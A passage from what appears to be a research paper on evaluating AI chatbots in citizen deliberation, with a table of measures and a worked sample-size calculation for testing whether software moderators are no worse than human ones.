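The choice of control group also matters, and Esterling, Neblo and Jewell (2025) provide a good model. With the help of two US senators, they recruited several hundred constituents to consider immigration reform, and randomly assigned them to discuss it online, think it through on their own, or only receive information. Discussion did better than solitary thought on several measures. Adding a fourth group that thinks the issue through with a chatbot would show whether the chatbot's effects are closer to those of discussion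 with other citizens or those of reading and thinking alone.

The table brings these choices together. The measures marked "all" suit any of the three uses.

| Measure | What it protects against | How it can mislead | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome: knowledge test with facts for each side, taken later without AI | People who feel informed but have learned little or only one side | People can know facts without understanding the arguments | All, especially advisor |
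| Outcome: change in the DRI | Agreement without shared understanding | The list may omit considerations; the score also rises if everyone adopts one account | Moderator, mediator |
| Outcome: stating an opponent's view, graded by the opponent | Approval of a text by people who still don't understand each other | Fluent people get better grades | Mediator, moderator |
| Outcome: net opinion change compared with a human-run or differently supplied version | Steering | The human or the other model may be the one that steers | All |
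| Outcome: spread and partisan gap | Homogenization of opinions, or parties moving apart | Movement toward the middle can be movement away from the truth | All, as a warning sign |
| Process: weight and number of minority arguments in the text | A majority that overrides everyone else | A common argument isn't necessarily a good one | Mediator |
| Process: DQI, reported by indicator and social group | Discussion without reasons or respect | Favors some ways of speaking | Moderator |
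| Process: speaking time and responses from others | Domination by a few | Equal turns don't mean that anyone listens | Moderator |
| Process: accuracy and balance of the AI's claims | Persuasion by falsehood or omission | Checkers may share the model's blind spots | Advisor, and any AI that adds content |
| Perception: satisfaction, feeling heard, holding back | Silencing that leaves no trace in a transcript | People like being agreed with | All, never alone |
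| Participation: share of invited people who come and stay | Losing people who distrust AI | A full room can still have a poor discussion | All, when organizers invite a sample |

Attendance belongs in the table, even though it isn't part of the discussion or an outcome of it, because every other measure describes only the people who came. The survey by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggests that those who stay away will mostly be people who see AI as risky.

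### Testing for "no worse than a human moderator"

A city that wants to replace human moderators with software needs only software that is not much worse than they are. The right way to check this is a noninferiority test, in which researchers decide beforehand how large a shortfall they would tolerate and pass the software only if the data rule out a larger one. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because small studies often miss real differences.

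The number of people needed in each arm of the experiment is

people per arm = 2 × standard deviation² × (1.645 + 0.842)² ÷ tolerated shortfall²

The figure 1.645 sets a 5 percent chance of passing software whose true shortfall is exactly the largest tolerated, and 0.842 sets an 80 percent chance of passing software that is truly as good as a human. Suppose, for example, that participants are scored from 0 to 10 on how well they explain both sides of an issue, the standard deviation is 3, and the city tolerates a shortfall of 0.5. Each arm then needs 2 × 9 × 6.18 ÷ 0.25, or about 445 people. At that size, the software passes if its average is no more than about 0.17 points below the human moderators' average.

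That calculation treats participants as independent, but members of a group hear the same arguments and become more alike in their answers. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that lies between groups. If it is 0.05 and each group has ten members, the required number rises by a factor of

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.45

Each arm then needs about 646 people, or 65 groups. Assuming a correlation of 0.02 would lower this to 525 people, and assuming 0.10 would raise it to 846.

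The Finnish experiment had 671 people in three arms of about 224. Under the same assumptions, each arm provides as much information as 154 independent people. An experiment of that size has an 80 percent chance of ruling out a shortfall of about 0.85 points, and a lower chance of ruling out a smaller one. If the software were 0.5 points worse, an ordinary significance test would detect the difference only about three times in ten. For comparison, average support for supervised drug consumption rooms rose by 0.7 points over the whole event. Herne and Grönlund's conclusion that the setting didn't affect outcomes is therefore compatible with a difference large enough to matter to a city.

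The real data may be more precise than this, because participants answered three surveys before the discussions and researchers can use those answers to predict part of the final ones. If the correlation between the earlier and final answers were 0.6 (another assumption), the unexplained standard deviation would fall from 3 to 2.4, and the smallest shortfall the experiment could reliably rule out would fall to about 0.68. Reporting a confidence interval for the difference between each pair of settings would make these guesses unnecessary.

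Neither more nor less support for a fuel tax counts as "worse", so a test of opinions should be two-sided and rule out differences of more than 0.5 in either direction. That takes about 617 people per arm if they are independent, or 894 if they are in groups of ten. Researchers would have to recruit even more to allow for dropouts. Parisi and colleagues recruited 796 people for their second experiment and kept 675, because they discarded a whole group whenever one member left during a round.

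A two-arm test of the 0–10 score would need about 1,290 people, a third more than the 962 who deliberated in the 2021 climate poll. Half of the groups would need trained human moderators, an expense that automation is supposed to avoid. The city would also have to justify letting the software score up to 0.5 points below human moderators. If human moderators raise the average score by 2 points over groups with no moderator, software that falls 0.5 short preserves most of the benefit. If they raise it by only 0.3, software could pass the test and still be worse than no moderator. A third arm with no moderator would measure how much human moderators help.
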